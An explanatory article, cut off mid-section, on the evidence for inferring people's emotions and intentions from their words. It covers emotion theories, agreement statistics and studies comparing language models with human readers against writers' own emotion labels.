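# Should language models attribute emotions and intentions to people from their words?

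## Feelings, intentions and the words that express them

People's words are evidence of what they feel and intend. Companies use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to answer requests, score customers' moods and look for signs that someone is in danger. Any of these jobs can involve attribution, which means treating a person as having a particular emotion or intention, by saying so, recording it or acting on it. Whether a model should do that depends partly on how good the evidence is, which may vary from one claim about a person to another.

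Take a message that someone sends to a colleague: "Fine. I'll redo the whole report myself tonight." A model might produce any of these statements about it:

- The text is negative.
- It reads as angry.
- The writer is angry.
- The writer wants an apology.
- The writer plans to stop cooperating.

In ordinary talk, people move from one statement to the next down a list like this without noticing. But a statement near the top can be true while all those below it are false, and checking each one requires different evidence.

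### From the text to the feeling

"The text is negative" is a statement about sentiment, which is whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. Sentiment in this sense is a property of the text, not of its author's mind. *Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2020), a survey of the field, gives this as the most common use of the term, though researchers also extend it to attitudes towards a product, or even the writer's emotional state. To check whether a text is negative, one needs only the text and a rule for scoring it.

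Even so, the message is hard to score. It contains no overtly negative word, and "fine" on its own is mildly positive, so a program that added up ratings for separate words might rate the message as positive. In a similar example from the survey, a speaker grumbles about another Monday and another week of hard work, conveying frustration without a single negative term. The survey also has an example in which the event is terrible but the speaker's feelings are unclear. Sarah remarks that the war in Syria has created a refugee crisis, but she may be a newsreader, and the sentence doesn't show whether the crisis saddens her. Mohammad notes that developers have to decide beforehand whether their system will assign the event's sentiment to her or treat her as neutral.

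"It reads as angry" is a claim about perceived emotion, the emotion that a reader takes the words to show. The evidence for it comes from showing readers the message and asking them what emotion they perceive. Their answers may well differ. The colleague who left the report half finished will probably hear more anger in the message than a stranger would, and both would be reporting their own perception correctly.

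"The writer is angry" is a claim about felt emotion, which is what the writer experiences. Researchers usually measure felt emotion by asking the writer. Expressed emotion is the emotion a writer puts into the words, whether or not they feel it. The writer of the message could be furious and have chosen a flat "Fine" to hide it. Or they could be calm, having expected all along to redo the report, and have feigned annoyance so that the colleague takes more care next time. In the second case, the message expresses anger and readers perceive it, but the writer doesn't feel it.

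Experienced, expressed and perceived emotion can be collected separately. In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) asked participants to recall an event and a social media post they had written about it. Participants labelled the emotion the event had caused and then, separately, the emotion in the post. Other people read some of the posts and tried to reconstruct these labels. *Expressions Causing Differences in Emotion Recognition in Social Networking Service Documents* (2022) uses a language model to look for sentences whose writers were angry but whose readers do not infer that anger.

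Builders of commercial and research systems are often less careful. In *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, Mohammad (2021) distinguishes what a speaker feels, what the speaker is trying to convey, what someone else thinks the speaker feels, and how emotional the language is, whoever's emotion it is. He warns that many systems capture only the last of these, although their stated goal is one of the others. A firm could sell a tool for finding angry employees that only finds angry-sounding sentences, including an employee's quotes from a customer.

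### Meaning and purpose

The apology and the plan to stop cooperating are the items on the list that concern intentions rather than emotions. A communicative intention is what a speaker wants the listener to understand from the words. At the least, this writer wants the colleague to understand who will redo the report, and when. Most readers would also infer an objection that the report was not good enough and that the writer should not have to fix it. One rough test is to imagine a reply. If the colleague wrote back "Great, thanks!", the writer could fairly complain that the colleague had missed the point, which suggests that the objection was part of what the writer meant.

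Now suppose the colleague fully understands the objection and does not apologise. The writer may be disappointed, but the colleague has not misunderstood the message. Wanting an apology is then a further purpose, something a speaker hopes to achieve beyond being understood, such as a motive or a plan. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a writer who intends the colleague to recognise a demand for an apology has made that demand part of the message. A plan to stop cooperating is less closely tied to the words. The writer might deliberately word the message to conceal such a plan, which would make the message poor evidence of it.

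Useful evidence of communicative intention comes mostly from the surrounding conversation: what the colleague had promised, whether these two people tease each other in this way, and how the writer answers "What do you mean?" The writer's conduct over the following week may be better evidence of a further purpose than anything in the message. Asking about a further purpose helps less than asking about feelings, because a person with a hidden plan has a reason to deny it. Bagdon and colleagues did ask the people who wrote the posts why they had posted and for what audience, which provided some evidence of purpose separate from the emotion labels.

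### Scales and labels

Researchers describe emotions either by name, such as anger or joy, or by position on scales. The two most common scales are valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is) and activation (how calm or stirred up a person is), which many papers call "arousal". *There is no happiness in positive affect* traces these two scales to a model by the psychologist James Russell, in which particular moods and emotions are combinations of the two. According to *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories*, anger combines displeasure with high activation, and sadness or lethargy combines it with low activation.

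One person might type the message about the report while seething and another while too tired to argue. The valence is the same but the activation differs, so a model could get the valence right and still name the wrong emotion. The same review separates emotions, which are about a particular event or person and are usually brief, from moods, which last longer and need not be about anything. If the writer is just in a bad mood, then "the writer is angry with the colleague" is wrong, even though the writer does feel bad.

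To test a model on any of this, researchers need emotion labels to compare its answers with. A self-report label comes from the person who wrote or spoke the words, and an observer label comes from another person or a machine. Most emotion datasets rely on observer labels, which are cheaper and easier to collect in bulk. Mohammad's ethics sheet points out that these labels usually record perceived emotion and that, where a majority vote decides the label, they record only what the majority perceived. Researchers can also let observers decline to choose a label. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave annotators 27 emotions, a "neutral" option, and "unrecognizable" for posts they could not confidently label.

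Self-reported labels may not describe felt emotion, though. Li and colleagues asked social media users to mark the emotions expressed in their own posts, not the emotions they felt while writing. Labels may also depend on when people give them. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) uses one dataset in which speakers rated their state right after a monologue and another in which speakers gave ratings after watching recordings of themselves. Someone who rates a recording may draw on what they see as well as what they remember feeling. Similarly, if a writer were asked a week later how they had felt when sending a message, their answer might be based partly on rereading it.

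### What a system can do with an inference

A model that infers that a writer is angry can use the inference to shape its reply without mentioning it. For example, when the writer asks for help with a report, the model might skip the cheerful preamble and go straight to the section that needs work. Mohammad argues that a system that converses with people benefits from telling which utterances can convey anger or sadness, and that without this ability its replies will be inappropriate or unempathetic. If the inference is wrong, the writer gets a slightly brisk answer, but they can't correct the mistake because they never see the inference.

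A model can also tell someone what emotion it attributes to a writer. If it tells the writer "You sound angry", the writer can disagree, although the remark may irritate someone who was not angry before. If a colleague pastes the writer's message into a chatbot and asks what it means, and the chatbot replies that the writer is angry, the writer is not there to object.

Finally, a system can store the inference as a score that others act on. A workplace tool might record 0.8 for anger and pass the number to a manager who never reads the message. The score stays on file after people have forgotten the message. The ethics sheet gives the example of an insurer that bases premiums on inferred emotions, which many people would consider inappropriate.

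Numerical scores also raise the question of calibration, which is how closely a judge's confidence matches how often the judge is right. If a well-calibrated system gives a hundred messages a score of 0.8 for anger, about eighty of them should count as angry by the standard used to calibrate it. If the developers used observers' labels, 0.8 is the chance that observers would call a message angry. A manager who takes it for the chance that the writer is angry has misread the score, even if the system is well calibrated.

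All of these uses count as attribution, whether or not the law restricts them. The EU's AI Act, for example, defines emotion recognition partly by the kind of data a system uses.

### Kappa, F1 and CCC

Studies of emotion in text and speech mostly report their results in a few statistics. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges who sort the same items into categories. It exists because the plain percentage of agreement misleads when one category is much more common than the others. Suppose two readers go through 100 messages and mark each as angry or not:

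| | Reader B: angry | Reader B: not angry |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A: angry | 5 | 5 |
| Reader A: not angry | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 messages out of 100, which sounds impressive. But each reader marks 90% of the messages as not angry. Had they handed out their labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of them. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the readers fill. With $p_o$ for observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

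$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

The percentages come from an example in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), where the labels are "pass" and "fail". If both judges labelled every item "pass", for example, they would agree completely but kappa would be undefined, because agreement above chance cannot be estimated when the labels never vary.

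Kappa between two readers shows whether they perceive the same emotions, while kappa between a reader and the writer shows how far the reader's label matches the writer's own. Two readers could agree on every message and still be wrong about every writer. More generally, James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, that high agreement shows that annotators are consistent, but not that they are measuring the intended thing.

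The F1 score suits cases where one set of labels serves as the answer key. For anger, precision ($P$) is the share of the messages marked angry that are angry according to the key, and recall ($R$) is the share of the key's angry messages that the judge found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If reader A's labels are treated as correct, reader B has a precision of 5/10 and a recall of 5/10, so the F1 for anger is 0.50. The three measures therefore give 0.90, 0.44 and 0.50 for the same hundred messages.

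F1 can hide whether a system's errors are mostly false alarms or mostly misses. Suppose a hundred people each write one message, and ten of them are angry. One system flags eighteen messages, eight correctly and ten as false alarms. Another flags four, all correctly, and misses six. Both have an F1 of 0.57. If the flags go to a manager, the first system wrongly reports ten people and the second wrongly reports none.

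When there are several emotions, researchers often average their F1 scores with equal weight and call the result macro F1. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, warns that some papers use the same name for a different formula, which averages precision and recall across emotions before calculating F1. The two results can differ by as much as 0.5.

For ratings on a scale, such as valence from 1 to 5, the usual statistic is the concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC. For two sets of ratings $x$ and $y$, with means $m_x$ and $m_y$, standard deviations $s_x$ and $s_y$, and Pearson correlation $r$,

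$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\,r\,s_x s_y}{(m_x - m_y)^2 + s_x^2 + s_y^2}$$

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of ratings follow a straight line, and it equals 1 whenever they fit a rising line exactly. *The Many-to-Many Mapping* (Pandit and Schuller, 2019) explains that it therefore ignores a constant offset or a stretched scale, while the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) penalises both. If three writers rate their own valence at 1, 2 and 3 and a model rates them at 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, but the CCC is only 0.25 because the model rates everyone two points happier than they report.

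In plain words, the values mean roughly this:

| Value | Cohen's kappa | F1 for one emotion | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No more agreement than the label frequencies would give by chance | Not one correct detection | No linear relation between the ratings |
| 0.3 | Three-tenths of the way from chance to perfect agreement | For example, 3 in 10 flags are right and 3 in 10 cases found | The ratings track each other loosely, or closely but with a large offset |
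| 0.8 | Four-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement | For example, 8 in 10 flags are right and 8 in 10 cases found | The ratings nearly match, in level as well as in pattern |

Kappa and CCC can also fall below zero, when judges disagree systematically, but F1 is never negative and has no fixed chance level. If ten messages in a hundred are angry, a judge who marks every message as angry gets an F1 of 0.18, and if fifty are angry, the same judge gets 0.67. An F1 of 0.3 may therefore be a good result for a rare emotion, but for a common one it can be worse than the score from marking every message.

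Papers often describe kappa values in words, but James notes that researchers do not all accept the same thresholds. On Landis and Koch's widely used 1977 scale, a kappa of 0.3 is "fair". *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* describes a stricter scale by McHugh, on which 0.3 is "minimal" and "strong" agreement begins at 0.8. McHugh had clinical laboratories in mind, where describing middling agreement too favorably could hide an unacceptable error rate.

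## Theories of emotion and what words could reveal

Kappa, F1 and CCC measure how closely a judge's answers match a set of labels, but they don't establish what a label such as "angry" refers to or how much of it could show in writing. Psychologists disagree about what an emotion is, and their theories lead to different expectations about what a message like "Fine. I'll redo the whole report myself tonight" could reveal.

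### Three theories of emotion

Basic emotion theory, which the American psychologist Paul Ekman made famous, holds that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise are distinct states with facial signals that people everywhere share. Its best-known evidence comes from Papua New Guinea. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a 2026 review, recounts how Ekman asked members of a preliterate community there to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died. Americans then tried to recognise the emotions in these poses.

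The theory concerns faces more than language, but it implies that the writer of the message either is or isn't angry, whatever words they chose. Politeness or self-control may keep the anger out of the text. A reader who infers anger is trying to identify a state that exists independently of the wording, much as a doctor diagnoses an illness from its symptoms.

Appraisal theory holds that an emotion arises from how a person evaluates a situation, such as how pleasant it is, how much effort it demands and who is responsible for it. Klaus Scherer developed a version of the theory in the 1980s, as did Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026), a test of emotion understanding in language models, describes a chain from the situation, through the person's reasoning and evaluations, to the emotion. The writer of the message is likely to feel anger if they blame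 the colleague for a careless draft, but guilt is more likely if they blame their own muddled instructions, even though the evening's work is the same. A reader can therefore infer an emotion from text that contains no emotion word, provided the text shows how the writer sees the event. This message describes the event but not whom the writer blames, which is one reason the writer's emotion is hard to infer.

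The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion gives concepts a larger role. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context*, a 2026 article on memory, explains that in such theories, emotions arise when the brain makes sense of sensations using concepts learned from experience and from other people. The writer's tight chest and unpleasant mood could become anger, or worry about the deadline, depending on the concept the brain applies. Words are then more closely connected to feelings than in basic emotion theory, because a person's concept of anger helps to produce the anger. But the writer may not have settled on an emotion for a reader to find behind the message. Edmund Rolls disputes the theory's foundations in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025). He argues that its emphasis on sensing the body's internal state fits the evidence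 badly, and instead treats emotions as states that rewards and punishments produce.

### The 2019 critique of reading faces

The best-known scientific critique of emotion reading is about faces. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) examined the "common view" that a scowl reveals anger, a smile reveals happiness, and so on, reliably enough for an observer to identify the emotion. Technology companies had built products on this view, and American security agencies had trained staff to apply it.

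The argument turns on the direction of the inference. Experiments mostly measure how often angry people scowl, but an observer needs to know how often scowling people are angry. With $A$ for anger and $S$ for a scowl, Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$p(A \mid S) = \frac{p(S \mid A)\,p(A)}{p(S \mid A)\,p(A) + p(S \mid \text{not } A)\,p(\text{not } A)}$$

Inferring anger from a scowl requires reliability (angry people usually scowl) and specificity (people who aren't angry rarely do). Both have to hold across situations and cultures, which the authors call generalisability.

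Barrett and colleagues count rates of 70% to 90% as strong evidence of reliability and rates of 20% to 39% as weak. They cite a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 people, in which the expected facial expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average. The correlation between the strength of the facial movements and the measured emotion averaged 0.31. People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but most of the time they do something else. In two field studies of judo, only 8 of 55 winners in one and 25 of 119 in the other produced the eye-crinkling smile that many researchers associate with real happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

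Few studies report how often the expected face appears without the emotion, so evidence on specificity is mostly missing. People scowl when they are concentrating or confused, and they can produce an eye-crinkling smile at will. How often this happens greatly affects how much a face reveals about emotion. Suppose people are angry in 100 of 1,000 moments and scowl in 22 of those. If they also scowl in 5% of the other 900 moments, that adds 45 scowls, and only about a third of all scowls come from anger. If they scowl in 1% of the other moments, about 71% do.

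On generalisability, the authors found no study that had measured people's spontaneous facial movements during emotional events in small, remote societies. Researchers had instead asked people there to interpret photographs, and the results depended on the method. Participants who chose from a short list gave the expected answer more often than those who used their own words. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpreted the wide-eyed, gasping face, supposedly the sign of fear, as a threat. Results were mixed even in Ekman's posing experiment, where 34 American students choosing among six words identified happiness 73% of the time and sadness 68%, but surprise only 27% and fear 18%. Guessing would have given about 17%.

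Barrett and colleagues conclude that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl, though they do not conclude that faces are meaningless. A recital of the EU's AI Act repeats their three objections. Barrett and colleagues also point out that researchers need an independent way of knowing that a person is angry, which better cameras would not provide. Bodily measurements have not provided one either. In anger, for instance, the skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. So researchers mostly ask people what they feel, even though some people are unaware of an emotion or unable to put it into words.

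### Replies to the critique

Basic emotion theorists can accept many of these numbers. They expect some variation and attribute it to social rules about what to show, deliberate suppression, cultural "dialects" and measurement error. Barrett and colleagues answer that the variation is too large for these factors to explain. This dispute may hardly matter to someone trying to read a face, because an observer can't see a scowl that politeness has suppressed, whatever the person feels.

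Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and two colleagues gave a different reply in *Mapping the Passions*, which appeared alongside the review. They argue that testing six emotions, each with one facial pattern, does not test facial expression in general. In their view, people distinguish dozens of emotions and express them through the face, body and voice, as in the smile of embarrassment or a sympathetic murmur. *Semantic Space Theory*, a later paper by Keltner, Cowen and a colleague, describes emotions as blends of twenty or more kinds without sharp boundaries. This differs from Ekman's view, which puts emotions in separate categories, and from Barrett's, because the paper treats concepts such as anger as more basic than valence and activation.

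Some evidence supports this richer picture. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a 2024 experiment in North America, Europe and Japan, found that facial expressions predicted at least 12 dimensions of emotional experience. Another 2024 paper, *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, points out that small samples bias studies towards theories with few dimensions, even when the data have many. The critics have a good case that the older experiments missed much of what faces convey. But the first experiment predicted aggregate experience, and a pattern that holds across many people may be a poor guide to what one of them feels.

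The two camps also agree more than their exchange suggests. Barrett and colleagues allow that facial movements might become diagnostic of emotion if researchers also measured enough about the person and the situation, and their critics want much the same measurements. Neither position supports software that labels someone "angry" because of a single scowl.

### From faces to words

The critique does not apply unchanged to text, because Barrett and colleagues judge faces largely against what people say they feel. If those reports were worthless, most of the studies showing that faces are unreliable would be worthless too. However, a participant answering a researcher's question about their feelings has less reason to mislead than someone writing to a colleague.

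People sometimes name a feeling outright. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 writers are angry, that ten of those write "I'm angry", and that three of the other 900 write it too, as a joke or while quoting someone. Then 10 of the 13 people who use the phrase (77%) are angry. In this invented example, the phrase has poor reliability, because 90 of the 100 angry writers don't use it, but good specificity, because only three of the other 900 do. A model would have fairly good grounds for attributing anger to someone who claims it, but almost none for deciding that everyone else is calm.

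Text can also describe what caused a feeling. In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett uses a photograph of a woman's face whose emotional meaning changes once the viewer sees the full picture, which shows Serena Williams triumphant after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. A sentence saying that she had just won would supply the same context. Sun and colleagues collected accounts, averaging 95 words, of recent emotional events. Accounts like these can supply much of the context that a cropped photograph leaves out. The researchers also asked the tellers how certain the situation had been, how much control they had had and who was accountable.

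A reader risks assuming that the writer feels what most people would feel. Appraisal theory gives a reason for caution, since it holds that a person's emotion depends on how they evaluate the event. Someone who writes that a long-ill parent has died may feel grief, relief or both, and the death alone doesn't show which. Many messages to chatbots and colleagues contain even less information.

Because people choose their words deliberately, they can use them to hide what they feel. The 2019 review describes an experiment by the psychologist Pamela Cole in which preschool children expected a reward but unwrapped something disappointing, such as a broken pair of cheap sunglasses. They smiled and thanked the adult who had given it to them, but they also slumped their shoulders and made negative remarks about the object. A transcript of the thanks alone would be misleading, but including the remarks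 would help correct it. A short work email from an adult may contain no such remarks.

The objection about generalisability seems to apply at least as strongly to language as to faces. Barrett and colleagues note that the six familiar emotion categories come from modern American English. They mention *gigil*, an irresistible urge to squeeze something cute, and *liget*, an exuberant, collective aggression, neither of which has a simple English equivalent. A model that sorts messages into English categories will still assign one of those categories to a message expressing either emotion. Communities also differ in whether they infer feelings at all. Himba people in Namibia and Hadza people in Tanzania are more likely than Westerners to assume that other people's minds are inaccessible, and they may describe a wide-eyed face simply as "looking".

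The way researchers ask questions can hide such differences. In some early studies, when participants gave an answer such as "she is just looking", the experimenters asked them for an emotion term instead. Text annotators who must choose from a fixed list face similar pressure, which is a reason to offer an option like the "unrecognizable" label that Li and colleagues used.

### One label in three datasets

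Even among English datasets, the same label may not mean the same thing. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (Öhman and Koufakou, 2026) compared three collections of labelled text: GoEmotions (54,263 Reddit comments), XED (27,202 lines of film subtitles) and BRIGHTER (5,643 social media texts). GoEmotions has 27 emotion labels and XED has eight, but all three datasets include anger, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. The researchers trained one language model with a separate output for each dataset, then had all three outputs score the same texts, so any difference in scores came from what the outputs had learned.

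On 2,765 texts from BRIGHTER, the output trained on BRIGHTER classified 70.8% as fearful, while the output trained on GoEmotions classified 7.6%. A company counting its fearful customers could get either answer, depending on the training data. Yet the two outputs largely agreed on how to rank the texts by fear, with a rank correlation of 0.90. GoEmotions labels nervousness separately from fear, but merging the two labels barely reduced the gap. Much of the gap came from how common each label was in the training data. Across all 30 comparisons (five emotions, with each dataset paired with each of the others in both directions), correcting for label frequency alone halved the average difference in scores.

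Surprise was a harder case because the outputs trained on XED and BRIGHTER ranked texts differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.33 on BRIGHTER texts. One text, by someone who had a black eye and a headache but was happy to have won, ranked near the 77th percentile for surprise on one output and the 5th on the other. Adjusting the scores in a way that keeps the texts in the same order can't fix this difference.

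Öhman and Koufakou also trained a separate model on each dataset and applied it to the other two. Compared with a model trained on the target dataset, the transferred models lost 55% of the ability to separate emotional from unemotional texts, and 82% for surprise. The choice of training dataset can therefore reverse a study's result. When the researchers compared 6,837 tweets from 2016 with 4,144 from 2017, the model trained on BRIGHTER detected more surprise in 2016, while the one trained on XED detected more in 2017. Both differences were too large to attribute to sampling, but human labels for the same tweets showed almost no difference between the years.

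The three datasets also differ in their source material and labelling rules, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of what annotators meant by "surprise". It also used a small model, RoBERTa, and a large chatbot might behave differently. But the result is relevant to any score from a trained classifier, because the classifier predicts the labels of a particular dataset. XED's labels describe lines that screenwriters wrote for characters, so there may have been no felt fear to detect.

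### Emotion concepts in models and people

Large language models learn emotion words from far more than one labelled dataset. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026), by researchers at Pennsylvania State University, uses appraisal theory to test whether the models' concepts of emotion have the same structure as people's. The researchers wrote and checked 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions. Each prompt named both the event and the emotion, in the form "Imagine that you recently... and you felt guilt." Participants and models rated the situation on 17 scales from Smith and Ellsworth's work, such as how pleasant it was. The 72 participants, all in the United States, rated 30 scenarios each. Eight models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, rated all 270.

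Each scenario becomes a point in 17-dimensional space, and each emotion becomes a cloud of points. Every model's clouds were tighter and further apart than people's. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to guess the emotion from the 17 ratings. It reached a macro F1 of 0.26 with the human ratings and between 0.63 and 0.80 with the models' ratings. Random guessing among the 15 emotions would give about 0.07. The models also resembled one another more than groups of people did, and two of the newest models had the sharpest categories.

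Some of the spread in the human scores comes from pooling different people, since each scenario's score averages about four raters, while each model rated every scenario itself. The researchers checked that sampling noise did not explain their results. They also found that each rater's tendencies were fairly stable from one half of their scenarios to the other, which suggests that the spread reflects real differences between people. A model has to handle those differences when it interprets a stranger's message.

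Assigning the models different nationalities in the prompt made almost no difference to this pattern. When the researchers left out the emotion's name, the models' categories became less sharp but stayed sharper than the human ones. Even with these sharp categories, the models inferred a different emotion from the intended one 47% of the time, although people had checked that the scenarios clearly evoked the intended emotion.

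*Too Categorical to be Human* compares concepts and does not measure how often models misread real people, but it suggests one way they might. If a user who survived an accident that killed a friend writes that they feel guilty, a model with a narrow concept of guilt may correctly label the emotion but respond as though the user had done something wrong and regretted it. This risk fits the distinction Barrett and colleagues draw between a prototype, which is the most typical case of a category, and a stereotype, which is an oversimplified belief that people apply too widely. The human ratings in *Too Categorical to be Human* overlapped heavily even though all the participants lived in one country, so a single typical pattern for each emotion would probably fit users around the world even less well.

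## How well felt emotion can be recovered from text

Sharp emotion categories would cause a model few errors if most people felt what is typical for their situation. Researchers test how well a reader recovers a writer's emotions by comparing the reader's guess with the writer's own report. Psychologists have long measured how closely one person's guess about another's thoughts or feelings matches what the other person reports, which they call empathic accuracy. People's empathic accuracy is fairly low, and it provides a human baseline for models.

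### Word counts and human judges

The simplest way to look for emotion in text is to count emotion words. Many psychologists do this with a program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which has lists of positive and negative words. Some have treated a rise in its negative score as a rise in negative feeling. *Emotional States vs. Emotional Words in Social Media* (2015) compared the frequency of such words with the self-reported emotions of 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users. The correlations were only 0.1 to 0.2.

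In the four studies of *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into...* (Kross, Verduyn and colleagues, 2019), young adults reported throughout the day how they felt. Their reports neither predicted nor were predicted by the emotion words in their Facebook posts. But human judges' ratings of how emotional the posts were did track the writers' feelings, so the posts contained evidence about feelings that the word counts missed.

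*The Language of Well-Being* (Sun, Kern and colleagues, 2020) found much the same in everyday speech. In the study, 185 students wore a device that recorded short stretches of their day, and they reported their emotions four times a day for a week. This gave 1,579 moments with both a report and enough speech to analyse. Students' scores for positive and negative words did not rise and fall with their reports. One possible reason is that "great" counts as a positive word even in "a great amount". The amount of speech was a better guide, since students talked more when they felt better (a standardised coefficient of 0.20, where 0 means no relation).

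People who listened to the recordings did better than the word lists. In *The Language of Well-Being*, the coefficient between listeners' ratings and students' reports, for changes within one student's week, was 0.37 for positive emotion and 0.16 for negative emotion. Listeners found it harder to tell which students were happier in general. Those correlations were 0.13 for positive emotion and 0.11 for negative emotion, and the second could easily be due to chance. The listeners also heard the students' voices, so a reader with only a transcript might do worse.

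*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a dataset in which outside annotators chose the writer's own emotion label about half the time. The language models tested in the paper did so about 40% of the time or more. The annotators were strangers, and a friend who knew the writer's habits and circumstances would probably do better. But a model usually lacks that knowledge too, so if it only matches the annotators' accuracy, it will often be wrong.

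### Posts that authors labelled themselves

Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison between people and models on social media posts. In their study, 123 Americans uploaded screenshots of 729 posts they had made in the past year. For each post, the author was given a list of 27 emotions and "neutral" and ticked every one they believed the post expressed. Six other people then labelled the post from the same list. Three of the six shared the author's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed on at least two of these.

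Five models received the same screenshots and instructions: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers took a majority vote within each group of readers and averaged the results across emotions:

| Readers | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People like the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
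| Models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The models outperformed people only in recall. They found half of the emotions that authors had marked, while people found less than a third. The models' precision was no better than that of people similar to the author. Averaged across emotions, about six in ten of the labels the models assigned were ones the author had not chosen.

The voting may explain part of the human shortfall. With 28 options, at least two of three strangers had to pick the same fine-grained label before it counted, so if one reader chose joy and another excitement, neither label might count. The models agreed with one another more than people did, so voting would have removed fewer of their labels. When the researchers scored each annotator separately and averaged over posts, recall was 0.39 for people like the post's author and 0.35 for people unlike them. The F1 scores were 0.30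 and 0.28, so a shared background helped only slightly. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race also made a very small but statistically significant difference.

All the readers did well when the words were explicit, such as "happy" for joy, "thank you" for gratitude, or a direct question for confusion. The worst mismatches often involved posts with few such cues. One author wrote a post introducing a pet dove called Toki, added a smiley face, and marked the post as expressing love, excitement and optimism. Other posts were Reddit comments that readers saw without the surrounding discussion.

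Some authors chose "neutral" for posts that seemed clearly emotional. They may have meant nothing emotional, or they may have rushed the task. Li and colleagues kept labels that looked spurious because nobody else could check whether they were sincere. Some of the disagreement is therefore noise in the labels, which even a perfect reader could not have predicted. More than half of the posts also included images, so the scores are not based on words alone.

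The writers also marked what their posts expressed, which may not be what they felt. Someone who posted a cheerful birthday greeting on a miserable day could honestly mark joy, and a model that marked joy would be scored correct despite being wrong about how the writer felt. Felt emotion is therefore probably harder to recover than an F1 of 0.40 suggests. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

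### Accounts of emotional events

*CAREBench* focuses on the experience itself and includes newer models. To build it, Sun and colleagues asked 1,000 people in the United States and Britain to recall a recent event that had affected them emotionally. A chatbot asked each person guiding questions and combined the answers into a short account, keeping the person's own words where possible. Each person corrected their account, then rated how strong their positive and negative emotions had been and chose all the emotion labels that applied.

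For 500 of the accounts, five strangers each read the text and tried to answer as the teller would. They chose fewer labels than the tellers did, averaging 3.2 negative labels against 3.4 and 3.4 positive labels against 4.1, where any applied. They also rated negative emotions as slightly weaker. Strangers chose nearly every emotion less often than tellers, with exceptions such as loneliness, panic, guilt and confusion.

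The best-known models in the test were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken. Their scores against the tellers' own answers were:

| Measure | Average stranger | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative labels, F1 averaged over accounts | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Negative labels, macro F1 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Positive labels, F1 averaged over accounts | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
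| Positive labels, macro F1 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Negative intensity, error (lower is better) | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Positive intensity, error (lower is better) | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Both models beat the average stranger at recognising negative emotions and at judging how strong an emotion was. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models are weaker than people at recognising positive emotions, and find that the models often miss hope, gratitude and inspiration. The table only partly supports this conclusion. People do better when the F1 score is calculated for each account and then averaged, but not when it is calculated for each emotion.

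The human figures are for a single typical reader, so they are a fair comparison for someone deciding whether to show a message to a chatbot or to a colleague who doesn't know the writer. Five strangers who pooled their answers might do better than any one of them.

Much smaller models scored nearly as well as the best ones. Averaged over accounts, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters scored 0.62 on negative labels and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion scored 0.60. Since far more capable models did only slightly better, the main limit may be how much the accounts reveal.

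The researchers tested this by also giving the models the teller's own ratings of control, accountability and other aspects of the event. Almost every model then judged the intensity of the emotions more accurately. Claude's error for positive intensity fell from 0.21 to about 0.17. The models' choice of labels changed less.

The models mostly did worse when they were also told to write out their own reasoning about how the teller saw the event and use it to infer the emotions. GPT-5.2's score for negative labels fell by 0.10 and Claude's by 0.06. The models tended to exaggerate in their reasoning, which may have affected their answers. A few facts from the teller helped more than the model's long speculation. The models had the most difficulty with accountability, control and certainty. This is a problem for a message like "Fine. I'll redo the whole report myself tonight", because its interpretation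 depends heavily on whom the writer blames.

Felt emotion is probably easier to recover from *CAREBench* than from most real conversations. The tellers picked events they found worth telling, and the chatbot's questions drew out context that a hurried message would omit. Even so, neither people nor models came close to fully agreeing with the tellers.

### Feelings in the moment

An account of a past event depends on memory. The SemEval-2026 Task 2 competition instead used American service workers' answers to the question "How are you feeling?" The workers wrote either a short essay or a list of feeling words, and rated their current valence on five levels and their activation on three.

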